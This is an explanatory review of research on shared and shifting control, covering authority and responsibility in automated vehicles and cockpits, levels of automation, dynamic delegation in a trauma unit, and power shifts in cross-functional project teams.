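# Shared and shifting control in teams of people and machines

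## Control, authority, ability and responsibility

In some teams one member is in charge from start to finish, while in others the lead passes between members as the work changes, and increasingly one of those members is a machine. Research on such teams comes from human factors, a field between engineering and psychology that covers how people work with equipment, and from studies of team leadership, which cover how people direct one another.

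In an airliner cockpit, only one of the two pilots flies at a time, and the other assists. They switch roles using fixed phrases. One says "I take control" and the other answers "You have it". The captain can take over at any time because of seniority, even if the co-pilot is the better flyer in that situation.

A rider and a horse are a less equal pair. The horse is stronger and faster, but the rider normally decides where they go. On a tight rein, the rider steers fairly directly. On a loose rein, the horse works out most of the details, and if something jumps out of a hedge, the horse may swerve before the rider notices. Engineers who design automated vehicles have used both the co-pilot and the horse as models for the machine. In each model, four things can vary separately: who has control, who is able to exercise it, who is permitted to, and who is responsible for what happens.

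### The four concepts and the rule that ties them together

Control means actually influencing how a situation develops. It works as a loop, in which an actor perceives the situation, chooses an action, carries it out and perceives the result. A driver who looks down at a phone is still steering, but the loop is open because the driver can't see the road to correct the steering. People can also be wrong about who has control. For example, a driver can press a button, see a light come on and believe that the car has taken over when the car could not accept the task.

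Ability means having the skill, information, time and other resources to exercise control in a given situation. Time is easy to overlook. An excellent driver with a quarter of a second left before a collision has less ability at that moment than a mediocre automatic brake.

Authority is permission, and there are two kinds. Control authority is permission to exercise a certain share of control, and change authority is permission to alter who holds how much. One example is HAVEit, a European research project of around 2010 on highly automated cars and trucks. Its vehicles had three settings, in which the driver did most of the work, the automation did about half, or the automation did most of it. Each setting fixed the control authority of both the driver and the automation. In ordinary driving, only the driver had change authority, so the automation could suggest a different setting but not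 switch to it. In an emergency that left the driver too little time to react, the automation also had change authority and could take full control by itself.

Responsibility is a duty that someone assigns before an event and accountability for the outcome afterwards. The duty is usually vague. Roughly, the makers are responsible for ensuring that the machine behaves as the state of the art requires, and the operator is responsible for using it as the manual describes. After an accident, a court may well divide the responsibility by percentage, for example 20 per cent to one party and 80 to the other. Responsibility for horses has long been divided in a similar way. The rider keeps most of it even on a loose rein, and the breeder or owner is responsible only if the horse behaves outside the accepted range for horses.

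A consistency rule connects the concepts. For any actor, measured in portions of control:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to influence, and they should have authority only over what they are able to handle. The first condition fails if a car drives itself completely and ignores the steering wheel and pedals, but the person in the driver's seat remains liable for every crash. Such responsibility without authority is unfair, and it doesn't improve safety because the threat of blame cannot change what the car does.

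The HAVEit engineers deliberately broke the second half. In the emergency described above, the driver had almost no ability left because no human could react quickly enough, but still had the authority to take the vehicle back. The engineers saw this inconsistency and accepted it because the law at the time required that a driver could always override the automation.

The two inequalities only set upper limits. A team in which nobody had any authority or responsibility would satisfy them, so a fuller version of the rule adds that whoever had more control should carry more of the responsibility. Ability can also push authority and responsibility up. People who rate their own abilities highly tend to want matching authority, and people can be responsible because they were able and free to act. For example, a bystander who could have helped a person in danger, and did not, may be held responsible.

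Sharing and shifting control works only if the parties agree on who is in control. If the driver believes that the car is steering, while the car's software has recorded the driver as steering, nobody steers. In the opposite mistake, both steer and work against each other. That is mostly an irritation, and the driver can end it by taking over, whereas a gap in control can put the car off the road. The pilots' spoken exchange guards against both mistakes because the transfer counts only when both have said their part. HAVEit used a nonverbal equivalent, in which the automation let go only after detecting signs that the driver had taken over, such as hands on the wheel together with some force on the wheel or a pedal, or a button press.

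### Sharing, trading and who makes the switch

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) named two ways of dividing a task in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people operate underwater vehicles from a distance. A person and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times. In these terms, the two pilots trade control, and the rider and horse share it, at least while there is some tension in the rein.

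The word "shared" has since spread well beyond that meaning. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, complain that even specialists apply it to any imperfect automation with a person nearby. In most of those arrangements the machine does the task while the person watches and occasionally takes over, which is traded control. They favour a stricter test, in which both parties must act within the same cycle of perceiving and acting, on a task that either could do alone under the right conditions. A warning light fails this test because the person still decides and acts alone. The computers that keep certain military aircraft stable in flight also fail it. The pilot and computer act at the same time, but the pilot could not do the computer's part, and the aircraft cannot fly without it.

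*Special issue on shared and cooperative control* (Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues, 2019) uses "shared and cooperative control" for joint work that may be simultaneous or alternating. Abbink co-authored both papers, so the difference is more a matter of wide and narrow usage than of disagreement. The narrow usage is more convenient for comparing cases, because sharing and trading control fail in different ways. A person who trades control away may lose track of the situation while the machine works, and then have to take over again quickly. A person who shares control stays involved, but may perform little better than when working alone. De Winter and colleagues, who wrote their article as a debate, agree in the end that trading works better in simple surroundings and sharing in moderately complex ones.

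A car and its driver can share control and trade control on the same trip. They share the steering when the car nudges the wheel while the driver steers. If adaptive cruise control (which keeps a safe distance from the vehicle in front) is on at the same time, they are also trading control of speed.

When control is traded, either the person or the machine can make the switch. In adaptable automation, the person changes the machine's share of the work, as a driver does by pressing the cruise-control button. In adaptive automation, the machine changes its own share, as when an emergency brake engages without instruction from the driver. The vehicle's location or signs that the driver is distracted can also trigger adaptive changes. The two kinds differ in which party holds change authority, and a single car can contain both.

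There is a real trade-off between them. People commit mode errors, acting correctly for one setting while the machine is in another, and such errors are more likely when the machine can change settings by itself. Adaptable automation avoids that particular surprise, but it leaves the person with one more thing to do, possibly at the worst moment, and it is no use at all when there is no time to press anything. (The terms are not entirely settled either. Van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *Designing by Degree*, a paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, call any human-machine team adaptive if it redivides its tasks as conditions change, whoever starts the change.)

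### Influence that colleagues accept

The permissions described so far come from outside the team. A designer, an airline or a legislature decides before the work begins who may do what, and investigators judge afterwards whether the actors followed those rules. Groups of people also decide among themselves who leads while they work, which management researchers call shared leadership.

Craig Pearce and Jay Conger defined shared leadership in 2003 as a process of mutual influence in which people in a group aim "to lead one another to the achievement of group or organizational goals". The influence often runs between peers, and sometimes up or down the hierarchy. In 2007, Carson, Tesluk and Marrone described it as a property that emerges in a team when leadership influence is spread over several members. Both definitions exclude teams in which one appointed leader does all the leading.

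Shared leadership, unlike the concepts in the engineers' vocabulary, depends on acceptance. An engineer can write a permission into software, and an organisation can write one into a job description, but neither can ensure that colleagues will follow. Somebody must be willing to offer direction, and the team must be inclined to rely on it.

A common way to measure shared leadership relies on team members' perceptions rather than on job titles or formal permissions. Researchers ask each member which of the others exert leadership and count each nomination as a tie. The density of the network is the number of ties divided by the number possible. In a team of five, each member can name four others, so 20 ties are possible. If everybody names the manager and the manager names nobody, there are four ties and the density is 0.2. If everybody names everybody else, it is 1. Centralization measures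 how far the ties converge on one person. Researchers subtract each other member's number of nominations from the highest number anyone received, add up the differences and divide by the largest total possible. When only the manager is named, the four differences are 4 each. Their sum, 16, is the largest possible in a team of five, so centralization is 1. When everybody names everybody else, it is 0.

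A person can therefore have permission without acceptance, or acceptance without permission. A manager whom everyone ignores has authority but little control, while a junior analyst whom everyone consults may steer a project without formal authority. Similarly, giving a machine control authority will have little effect if its users leave it switched off. De Winter and colleagues list disuse, people's failure to use automation that could help them, among the standard pitfalls.

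Shared leadership fits less comfortably with the consistency rule. Some definitions include shared responsibility for outcomes, so that the whole team answers together, whereas the rule limits what each actor answers for separately. A group can be jointly accountable for a decision that one member pushed through and another had no say in. (Whether the practice makes teams perform better is a further question, and the studies do not all agree.)

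### Dividing the work in advance

For a long time engineers hoped to divide work between people and machines in advance. *Human engineering for an effective air-navigation and traffic-control system* (Fitts, 1951), a report for American air-traffic planners that Fitts edited and wrote with nine colleagues, contained eleven statements about which functions people perform better and which machines perform better. Later writers nicknamed the approach MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Read literally, it is a method in which the designer gives the machine the functions it performs better and leaves the rest to the person.

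Some of the Fitts report has aged. It said that computers were faster and more accurate than people at deduction, but that nobody had built a machine that could reason inductively. The claim about induction is hard to maintain now that machines routinely learn patterns from examples. The report's warning that nobody could foresee what machines might be built to do has lasted better.

Comparing people with machines also tends to favour the machine in the long run, a problem Fitts himself noted in 1962. If psychologists understood exactly how a person performs a function, they would have a mathematical model of it, and engineers could then build a device to do it as well or better. On this view, people keep a task mainly because nobody yet understands how they do it. Other critics, including Sidney Dekker and David Woods in 2002, argued that strengths and weaknesses are not fixed, because automating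 a task changes the remaining job and so creates new strengths and weaknesses in the person doing it. The list also permanently assigns each function to either a person or a machine, although either could do many tasks acceptably, and the choice could depend on which is busy.

The list survived all this, probably because its central idea is hard to fault as a first approximation. There is reason to automate a task that a machine clearly does better than people, and usually no point in automating one that it doesn't. When Older and colleagues collected practitioners' opinions in 1997, they found that the list was still the most widely used technique for allocating functions.

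Levels of automation allow control to be divided by degree instead of assigned entirely to a person or a machine. Sheridan and Verplank set out ten levels on a single scale, where more automation meant less human control. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers could then choose a level for each stage, so a system might gather and sort information almost unaided but leave the choice of action entirely to a person. They also acknowledged that automation changes human activity instead of merely replacing it, and gave this as the reason to choose levels carefully.

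### What a level leaves out

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, judged levels of autonomy "incomplete and insufficient" as a basis for designing complex human-machine teams because they take too little account of how the members depend on one another. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) gives the fuller argument.

Allocation assumes that a job can be divided into pieces, each with one owner, in which case nobody needs to coordinate anything. Collaborative work is rarely like that, because what one party does depends, over a whole sequence of actions, on what the other does. Two musicians playing a duet, for example, are doing something different from two musicians playing solos, even if the notes are the same.

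Johnson and colleagues distinguish hard dependence from soft dependence. A hard dependence exists when a party lacks a capacity that the task requires, as when a robot that can lift 50 pounds has to move a 60-pound box. A soft dependence is an optional opportunity to do better by working together, as when one colleague mentions that it has started to rain, or another that she is running late. Their impression, for which they give no measurements, is that the way teams handle these optional exchanges often distinguishes great teams from good ones. Meeting one dependence can also create another. A blind person who takes on a guide dog gains help with navigation but now needs to tell the dog where to go.

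A robot that fetches a coffee mug by planning its route, driving there and picking the mug up would rank as highly automated on most scales. It sometimes fails to recognise the mug, though, and a person could easily help. A designer can't tell from the level of automation whether that help will work in practice. It will work only if the person can see what the robot has detected, has some notion of when it will get stuck, and can tell it which object to take. Johnson and colleagues call these requirements observability, predictability and directability. They apply in both directions, since the robot also needs suitable signals from the person.

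Their practical tool is a table that breaks the task into subtasks and lists the capacities each requires and the possible arrangements of who performs and who supports. Colours mark how well each party could do its part. If a performer is capable but unreliable, and a supporter could improve the reliability, there is a soft dependence that the designers can choose to build for. The method gives far more information than a rating from one to ten, but takes correspondingly more work.

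The argument for keeping levels is that people need short terms to talk with. Van Tuijn and colleagues took an eight-level scale from NASA, which already rated each step of a decision cycle (observe, orient, decide, act), and named the levels. At level 4, "task delegation", the machine proposes tasks and the person chooses. At level 6, "goal delegation", the person sets goals, the machine generates tasks and begins the best one, and the person can intervene only once it is under way. They built a screen for each of these two levels for an operator who supervises uncrewed boats, and took two naval experts through an increasingly urgent scenario. Neither level was better throughout, so they designed a mixture in which the machine does most of the observing and a first interpretation by itself, ranks the options for the person to decide on, and acts alone only on routine manoeuvres. Two other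 experts who assessed the mixture also wanted different levels at different steps.

Evidence from four experts and a concept design cannot show that the arrangement would work at sea, but it lends some support to the more modest claim that naval officers, engineers and policy-makers can use a common scale to specify what they want. The details of that scale still matter. At level 4, the machine goes ahead with its own proposal if the operator chooses nothing within a set time. The operator still counts as "in the loop", and a failure to respond is treated as consent. An officer busy with several other boats might then be held responsible for an action that went ahead because he was not looking at the screen. The consistency rule is meant to catch this kind of gap between responsibility and ability.

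Levels of automation are less well supported as predictions of how operators behave. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of levels built on human information processing may not describe operators' behavior in complex systems, and that the mismatch with real observations is frustrating. Levels remain a way to record what designers intend, but the analysis of dependencies is needed to find out whether the people and machines involved can carry it out.

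To describe a team in which control can move, it is more informative to say who acts, who may move control, what triggers the move and who is responsible for the result than to label the overall arrangement. In the cockpit, the pilot flying acts, and the captain may move control at any time. The trigger is a pilot's judgement, spoken aloud and confirmed. The pilot flying is responsible for the flying to the extent of their ability, but if a less experienced co-pilot causes an accident, the captain will usually have to answer for it as well.

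## Trauma teams: one leader at a time, changed within minutes

In a hospital trauma team, as in a cockpit, the most senior person can take over at any time. But control in a trauma team moves among three people instead of two, can change hands several times while they treat one patient, and usually does so without anyone saying a set phrase. In *Dynamic Delegation*, Klein, Ziegert and colleagues (2006) described how senior leaders in one American trauma unit repeatedly handed the active lead to juniors and took it back as the task changed. They called this practice dynamic delegation.

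Klein and her co-authors gave the hospital a pseudonym, but Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where Klein taught, identified it as the Shock Trauma Center in Baltimore. It admitted more than 7,000 patients a year. About 40 per cent had been in car crashes, and the rest had been injured, in roughly equal numbers, by violence, falls, and accidents at work or during recreation. The unit resuscitated patients, which means it got their breathing and other vital functions stable enough for them to go to surgery, a hospital ward or home.

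Each patient's team usually had an attending surgeon (a senior member of staff), a fellow (a doctor taking an extra year in trauma after finishing specialist training), three to six residents (doctors still in specialist training), an anaesthesiologist, a nurse and a technician. The team worked together for 15 to 60 minutes. The unit assigned a different resident and nurse to the next patient, and other members might have gone off shift by then. Residents stayed for a month or two, fellows stayed for three months, and even attendings worked there only 60 to 80 hours a month. As a result, team members had often never worked together before, yet they had to treat patients who might die within minutes while the newest members were still being trained.

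The researchers worked in two phases. They first interviewed 10 members of the unit and spent over 150 hours watching the treatment of about 100 patients. They then wrote a provisional description of how leadership worked, interviewed 23 more people about it, and watched for another 100 hours, covering about 75 more patients. About 40 per cent of the second group called the description entirely accurate, and the others suggested changes. (Asking people whether a summary is right invites them to agree, so this is a fairly gentle check.)

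### Three positions and one active leader

Interviewers first asked who led the team, and people gave different answers. Some named one leader, though not the same one, and others named two. Most named three, the attending, the fellow and the admitting resident (the resident assigned to that patient). They rarely talked about particular doctors, and instead described what "the attending" or "the fellow" usually does. Klein and colleagues call such leadership deindividualized, because the unit attaches it to positions rather than to individuals. A nurse can follow a fellow who arrived that week because she knows a fellow's role.

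Any of the three could perform four functions. Leaders gave strategic direction by setting out the plan, deciding which injury to treat first and revising the plan when new information came in. They monitored the team, either by looking in occasionally or more closely, as when a fellow stood behind the resident and asked which X-rays he wanted. They taught procedures to less experienced members. They also treated the patient themselves, typically for the most critical and complex procedures. Most theories of leadership treat motivating people as central, but it was not one of the four functions, presumably because people trying to save a life did not need encouragement.

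Only one person at a time was supposed to be the active leader, whose role was mainly to give strategic direction, while another leader could watch or teach. One fellow said that if nobody fills the role while a patient is dying, everyone looks around for someone to speak up. As soon as one person does, the nurses start taking that person's orders and the work improves. In the terms used for pilots, the three leaders trade control, though Klein and colleagues call the arrangement shared leadership because three positions have a part in it.

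The active leader was often not the most senior person present, but rank strictly determined who could take over. The fellow could always take over from the resident, and the attending could always take over from either, but nobody could take over from a person of higher rank. One resident, who had opened a patient's chest in an emergency only once, said it would be uncomfortable to tell a senior doctor that things were under control and the doctor should step back.

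The researchers watched one attending use this right with little fuss. A helicopter had brought in the victim of a car accident, and the team was already at work when he arrived a few minutes later. He glanced at the patient, said nothing, and took a chair about eight feet from the foot of the bed, where he drank a soda and made notes. The fellow was leading. A few minutes later the patient moaned several times. The attending walked over to stand next to the fellow, asked some questions, ordered specific tests and procedures, and went back to his chair. Within minutes, the lead had passed from the fellow to the attending and back again. The researchers thought this was typical of many of the cases they saw.

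Control moved up and down the ranks in this episode, but change authority stayed at the top. The attending, not the fellow, decided when to take the lead and when to return it. A fellow had the same power over a resident, but the attending could overrule the fellow. Klein told Knowledge at Wharton that the hierarchy allows the flexibility, because leaders are comfortable delegating as long as they know they can take back control.

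The signals for a change of leader were informal. Residents said that a senior might appear at their shoulder, and they would step aside to give access to the patient. Or the senior began to speak more, and the others recognised someone of higher rank and turned to them. One attending said that his tone became emphatic when he wanted the team to know it was going to do things his way. None of these signals includes the confirmation that pilots require. Rank can partly replace it, since everyone knows whose orders to follow when two doctors give conflicting ones. Rank helps less when a senior withdraws silently, because the junior has to notice that the lead has come back. In principle, each could briefly think the other is leading, though Klein and colleagues do not describe such a gap.

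### What prompts a senior to step in

Senior doctors were more likely to take the lead when the patient needed immediate treatment to survive, or when the case was unfamiliar to the people treating it, especially the residents. In a routine case, the admitting resident directed the team, the fellow watched from a short distance without comment, and the attending might move away.

Personal style also affected the decision. Interviewees described some attendings and fellows as micromanagers and others as laid back. In his first week, one resident worked for an attending who liked to do everything himself, and later for one who sometimes stood back without even putting on gloves. The same patient might therefore have a resident in charge on one shift and an attending on the next, so a set of rules matching leaders to cases would not fully describe this system.

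The third condition was seniors' confidence, both in their juniors and in themselves. Seniors handed over more readily to juniors they trusted, and they quickly decided whom to trust. One resident thought two days were enough to see who was competent, partly from how often superiors agreed with that person's plans. Seniors also needed to trust their own skills. One attending told his residents that he could fix whatever they got wrong, and he would not let them attempt anything he could not fix. According to a resident, another attending did the procedures himself, possibly because he was not comfortable enough with them to let anyone else try.

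Under the consistency rule, nobody's authority should exceed their ability. A resident attempting a procedure for the first time has more authority than the ability they have shown, so the resident alone breaks the rule. A training hospital cannot avoid this, because every surgeon has to do each procedure for the first time. The attending's ability to correct mistakes covers the difference, provided the attending is close enough to use it. This is less certain when two patients arrive together. One attending said that he then has to ask himself whether he can trust the fellow alone for ten minutes while he is fully occupied with the other patient. During that time he is still allowed to take over from the fellow but is hardly able to.

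Management textbooks mostly describe a slower kind of delegation, in which a superior gives a subordinate a specific task and the authority to carry it out, then leaves it with them. Gary Yukl's *Leadership in Organizations* advises managers to avoid taking back control of a delegated task. Carrie Leana's research at an insurance company in the 1980s found that, much as in the trauma unit, supervisors delegated less when the decision was important and more when they trusted the subordinate. But she measured delegation by the size of the claims that each adjuster had authority to settle, which is a fairly stable arrangement. In the trauma unit, seniors handed over leadership of the whole team and took it back, sometimes within one case.

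### Why the changes caused little trouble

The researchers saw and heard of few conflicts over residents being interrupted or attendings having to stand by while someone did the job more slowly. They attributed this partly to routine. Teams followed the Advanced Trauma Life Support manual, which the American College of Surgeons publishes and which several of the unit's own attendings had helped to write. It prescribes the order of the first steps, starting with airway, breathing and circulation. A shared sequence makes delegation safer, because juniors do not have to invent a plan for ordinary injuries. It presumably also makes it easier for a senior in a chair to see that something is out of order.

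Surgical tradition supported both handing over the lead and taking it back. Surgeons expect people to respect rank, but they also expect seniors to teach, as in the old motto "see one, do one, teach one". The unit's two main values were training and patient care, so seniors let juniors lead in order to teach them and took over again when they thought the patient needed it. Because juniors knew that seniors stepped in for the patient's sake, they could accept an intervention without treating it as a judgement on them. Klein and colleagues think that attaching leadership to positions had the same effect.

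The nurses ranked below the residents but had much more experience of the unit. They would tell a resident to stop doing something wrong, or fetch the attending, so a nurse could prompt a change of leader without having permission to make one. Residents complained every month that the nurses had too much power, but the attendings disagreed. One attending described signing what amounted to a blank order form and taking responsibility for what the nurses did under it.

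Short stays also helped. A fellow who found an attending difficult could wait until the attendings changed at the end of the week, and nurses could count the days until a weak group of residents left.

Klein and colleagues think the practice needs three conditions. Seniors would never hand over the lead unless they were committed to developing novices, or take it back unless they were committed to reliable work, and they could do neither without a clear ranking by expertise. Routines, expert nurses, fixed periods of training and leadership by position make the practice easier, but it might exist without them. The researchers suggest that it is also likely in apprenticeships, doctoral programmes and law firms. They present this argument as reasoning from one case, and they did not remove any condition to see what happened.

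The researchers also argue that training and safety conflict less than they seem to. Seniors let juniors make and learn from small errors, and step in before those errors grow. When a motorway pile-up brings in many patients at once, the unit can cope only if the seniors have trained the juniors in the weeks before. But the researchers doubt that dynamic delegation encourages a whole team to learn something new together, since it depends on the assumption that seniors know best. In earlier work by Amy Edmondson and others, cardiac surgery teams learning an unfamiliar operation did better when their leaders played down differences in status.

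### Directive and empowering leaders

For *Team leadership and coordination in trauma resuscitation*, Yun, Faraj and colleagues (2003) spent six months observing admissions, shadowing teams and interviewing specialists to learn which leadership style suits which case. They distinguished directive leadership, in which the attending makes the decisions and instructs the team, from empowering leadership, in which the attending delegates decisions and a resident leads the team for that patient.

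Sims, Faraj and Yun (2009), in *When should a leader be directive or empowering*, later described five stages in handing over to a resident. The resident first watches the attending treat the patient and often explain the decisions aloud. Next, the attending asks the resident for recommendations but still performs the procedures. The resident then performs them with the attending beside them. After that, the attending moves to the edge of the treatment bay and saves most comments for later. Finally, the resident has full responsibility for the case while the attending is elsewhere in the building. Control passes gradually in these stages, whereas in the episode with the chair the lead changes hands outright. The two accounts are compatible if the stage determines how far away the attending normally stands and the patient's condition determines when the attending comes back.

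The severity of the injury and the resident's experience both affected which style attendings chose, but severity mattered more. An anaesthesiologist said he gave residents more latitude with young, healthy patients, and warned them that with sicker ones he would have "a very quick whistle". Residents typically had little freedom when their year began on 1 July and a great deal by the following June, except in unusual cases.

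*Contingent Leadership and Effectiveness of Trauma Resuscitation Teams* (Yun, Faraj and Sims, 2005) also proposed and tested a model based on severity and experience. Directive leadership was more effective when the injury was severe or the team inexperienced, while empowering leadership was more effective when the injury was less severe and when the team was experienced. Empowering leaders also gave the team more opportunities to learn. These findings suggest that attendings had a reason beyond habit to step in for the worst cases.

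It is harder to judge how strong the test's evidence is. Sims and colleagues call it a quantitative experiment, but *Leadership and Teamwork in Trauma and Resuscitation* (Ford, Menchine and colleagues, 2016), a review of 16 studies, lists it as observational with an unknown sample size. The test is also not fully independent of the Klein study. Yan Xiao co-authored both *Dynamic Delegation* and the 2003 fieldwork, and both groups describe a world-leading trauma centre in the mid-Atlantic United States, so they may have watched the same surgeons.

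Seniors in the trauma unit became more directive when cases were unfamiliar, but there is evidence against this approach. In *Participative or Directive Leadership Behaviors for Decision-Making in Crisis Management Teams* (Post, De Smet and colleagues, 2022), 72 teams managed simulated crises in randomised experiments. Participative leadership led to more accurate decisions in unfamiliar emergencies, while directive leadership led to faster and more accurate decisions in familiar ones.

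The conflict is smaller than it looks. The emergency in the experiments was unfamiliar to the team, but a case that is new to the residents may be one the attending has seen many times and can direct from experience. Inviting participation also differs from delegating. A leader who invites participation asks for other people's views before deciding, or decides jointly with them, while a leader who delegates hands the decision over. An attending can therefore take back the lead and still ask the fellow what he thinks. When nobody in the room has seen the injury before, the experiments give the attending a reason to ask.

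### Effects on patient care

Klein and colleagues cannot say whether dynamic delegation saves lives. They studied one unit and described what its teams had in common, but did not compare more and less effective teams or patient outcomes. They do not claim that the system is the best possible for trauma care. They relied most heavily on interviews, and they observed the teams from about ten feet away, without medical training. Their report of few errors is therefore better evidence that the teams had little visible friction than that they made few clinical mistakes.

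Evidence on leadership in general is somewhat better. Ford and colleagues found that strong leadership was associated with faster and more complete care, such as finishing the standard examinations of the patient, but most studies did not measure patient outcomes. They also report that teams scored lower when their leader took an active part in treatment, which they attribute to the leader being unable to oversee the rest. This counts against the attending taking over a critical case by operating as well as directing, although leaders may also be more likely to join in when things are already going badly. The review also cites video recordings of 268 cases at two trauma centres, where care was faster and doctors agreed more when emergency physicians and surgeons decided together than when either decided alone or both decided separately. A team can evidently have one active leader who still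 consults others on decisions.

*Simulation-Based Team Leadership Training Improves Team Leadership During Actual Trauma Resuscitations* (Fernandez, Rosenman and colleagues, 2020) reports the strongest test so far of whether better leadership improves care. It was a randomised trial at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, where residents led the trauma teams under the direct supervision of attendings and senior residents. The researchers assigned 79 residents to either a four-hour course with simulated patients or the standard orientation, and 60 completed the study. Raters who did not know which training a resident had received scored videos of 360 real resuscitations.

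The course changed how residents led. Their average leadership score afterwards was 11.3 out of a possible 38, against 7.2 in the comparison group. The estimated chance that a resident would explicitly take the lead rose from 14 to 42 per cent. The low starting figure suggests that unspoken changes of leader are common outside Baltimore too.

Patient care barely differed, with average scores of 62.4 for the trained group and 60.4 for the other, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Across all the videos, better leadership scores went with better care scores, and a statistical model attributed a gain of about 3.4 points in care to training's effect on leadership. The same model estimated the total effect of training at only 1.2 points, with an uncertainty range from a loss of 3.2 to a gain of 5.8. Since the researchers randomised training but not leadership, the link between leadership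 and care could partly reflect something else, such as some residents being better at both. The trial was also too small to detect a difference in deaths.

The trial tested a course for leaders and did not compare ways of passing leadership between them. Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully account for other team members taking over leadership during a case. In the Baltimore system, team members were supposed to take over from one another in this way.

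## Project teams in which power follows the task

In the trauma unit, rank determined who could take the lead from whom. Rank is less useful for deciding this in a cross-functional team, whose members come from different departments or professions to work on one project. An engineer, a designer and a marketing specialist may have equal rank, and each knows things that the others don't. If the lead moves between them, it has to move on some basis other than seniority.

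### Follett's law of the situation

In *The Giving of Orders* (1926), the American management writer Mary Parker Follett told an audience of managers that the person giving an order and the person receiving it should study the problem together, work out what it requires, and then both obey that requirement. She called it the law of the situation.

Follett's model was the relation between equals. The heads of sales and production do not give each other orders. Each studies the market, and they decide as it demands. Follett wanted foremen and workers to deal with each other in the same way. She said that her own cook or stenographer sometimes pointed out what a situation required, and that if she agreed, she accepted it even when it reversed an order she had given.

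Follett wanted to avoid both the overbearing boss, whose manner of giving orders she blamed for a great deal of industrial trouble, and the supervisor who gives practically no orders. In her example of the second, the head of a shop's cloak department calls out that a customer is complaining about a promise made by Sadie, a saleswoman. Sadie jokes that some customers would complain in heaven, and nobody works out what to do next time. Under the law of the situation, the department head and Sadie would decide together how to handle such complaints, and both would keep to the decision.

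Follett also had a theory of why people resist orders. She described a boy who always answered "I won't" when his mother told him to fetch a pail of water, and then fetched it. She thought he resented being commanded by a person but could see that somebody had to get the water. If she was right, people will accept direction from a colleague more readily when they can see why the work requires it.

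The law does not cover cases where people see the situation differently. Follett expected at least as much disagreement under her method as before, and thought that joint study would make it useful. She wanted employees to help plan an order before the manager gave it, but added that "after the order has been given the subordinate must obey". The cook's correction took effect only because Follett recognised it as right. In the terms used for the HAVEit cars, the employer kept change authority, so the cook could influence the decision but had no permission to make it.

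Follett also recognised that the situation keeps changing, partly because carrying out an order changes it. An order that was right in the morning may be wrong by the afternoon, so she thought managers had to keep drawing new orders from the work as it developed. She did not say who should direct the work when the change makes someone else the expert.

### When one member's knowledge becomes more relevant

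In *The Riddle of Heterarchy*, Aime, Humphrey and colleagues (2014) studied teams in which relative power shifts to whoever has the resources the current task needs. They called such a team a power heterarchy. In a hierarchy, the same people hold the most power whatever the task.

*A Tale of Two Hierarchies* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines power as unequal control over resources that others value, and status as the respect that others give a person. Power in this sense is also different from rank. In a project team, the valuable resource is often knowledge, and its value depends on what the team is doing.

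Suppose a team is developing an electric kettle. While it works on the heating element, the engineer's knowledge matters most, and the others largely follow her recommendations. When the team turns to the price, the marketing specialist's knowledge becomes more relevant and the others need him more, though his job title hasn't changed. He begins to assert himself more, perhaps by proposing a plan or ruling out options. The engineer may accept this because she sees that he knows the market. She may also resent it, and argue with him or stop volunteering what she knows about the costs.

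The researchers began with 21 interviews in 12 teams. They then ran an experiment in which 45 cross-functional teams worked on three tasks, to examine how power moved as the demands on the team changed. They analysed 516 directed pairs of members, which treat an engineer's power over a marketing specialist separately from the specialist's power over the engineer. A team of four therefore has 12 directed pairs. Studying pairs is more informative than ranking the whole team, because power can shift between two members while everyone else's relations stay the same.

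Shifting power made teams more creative only when their members saw the shifts as legitimate, that is, when they thought it proper for the person who gained power to use it at that point. In the kettle example, if the engineer accepts the marketing specialist's lead, the team can use both his knowledge and hers. If she thinks he is simply seizing an opportunity, he may get his way on the price, but the team may lose her contribution, even though power went to the expert.

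Creativity is a property of a whole team, so the evidence on it comes from 45 teams, not 516 independent pairs. An effect that appears only under a certain condition is also harder to estimate than a simple difference. Legitimacy depends on members' perceptions, and people who are pleased with how a project is going may judge their colleagues' behaviour more kindly. Creativity is the kind of result that most obviously benefits from combining different people's knowledge, so the experiment is weaker evidence about teams that mainly need speed or few errors.

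In these teams, the member whose knowledge the task needs leads, and the lead moves when the task changes. No single member has the authority to move it. One person asserts the lead and the others accept or refuse, a process researchers call claiming and granting. An engineer who wants to end a marketing specialist's lead therefore has to persuade the others, whereas in the trauma unit's dynamic delegation a senior could end a resident's lead whether or not the resident agreed.

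In a 2007 study of 59 consulting teams, Carson, Tesluk and Marrone found more shared leadership where members had a common purpose, supported one another and had a say in how the team worked. Coaching from a manager outside the team also helped. They argued that this coaching matters most when the team has not developed a common purpose by itself, so even a team without an internal boss may depend on someone above it.

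### Do teams that share leadership perform better?

Many more studies have examined shared leadership without testing whether power moves with the task. *A meta-analysis of shared leadership and team effectiveness* (Wang, Waldman and Zhang, 2014) combined 42 independent samples and estimated a correlation of .34 between shared leadership and team effectiveness, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

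That is a moderate relation. Shared leadership would account for about 12 per cent of the variation in effectiveness between teams. If both measures followed a bell curve, a team with more shared leadership than most would have about a 61 per cent chance of being more effective than most, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated.

The correlation was .34 when members shared "new-genre" leadership, which includes inspiring people and giving them a vision, but only .18 when they shared traditional forms, such as organising the work and showing concern for colleagues. This slightly weakens the case for a power heterarchy. When the marketing specialist takes over the pricing, he is mostly organising work, and the evidence that teams benefit from sharing that kind of leadership is weaker.

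Wang and colleagues also defined effectiveness broadly. They found that shared leadership was more strongly related to members' attitudes and to how they worked together than to the team's performance. People who share leadership may well enjoy working together more without producing much better work. However, shared leadership was still related to performance after the researchers accounted for vertical leadership (leadership by a superior).

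D'Innocenzo, Mathieu and Kukenberger (2016), in *A Meta-Analysis of Different Forms of Shared Leadership-Team Performance Relations*, concentrated on performance. They combined 50 results from 3,198 teams, including unpublished studies, and also found a positive relation. (Including unpublished work matters because journals tend to prefer studies that find something.)

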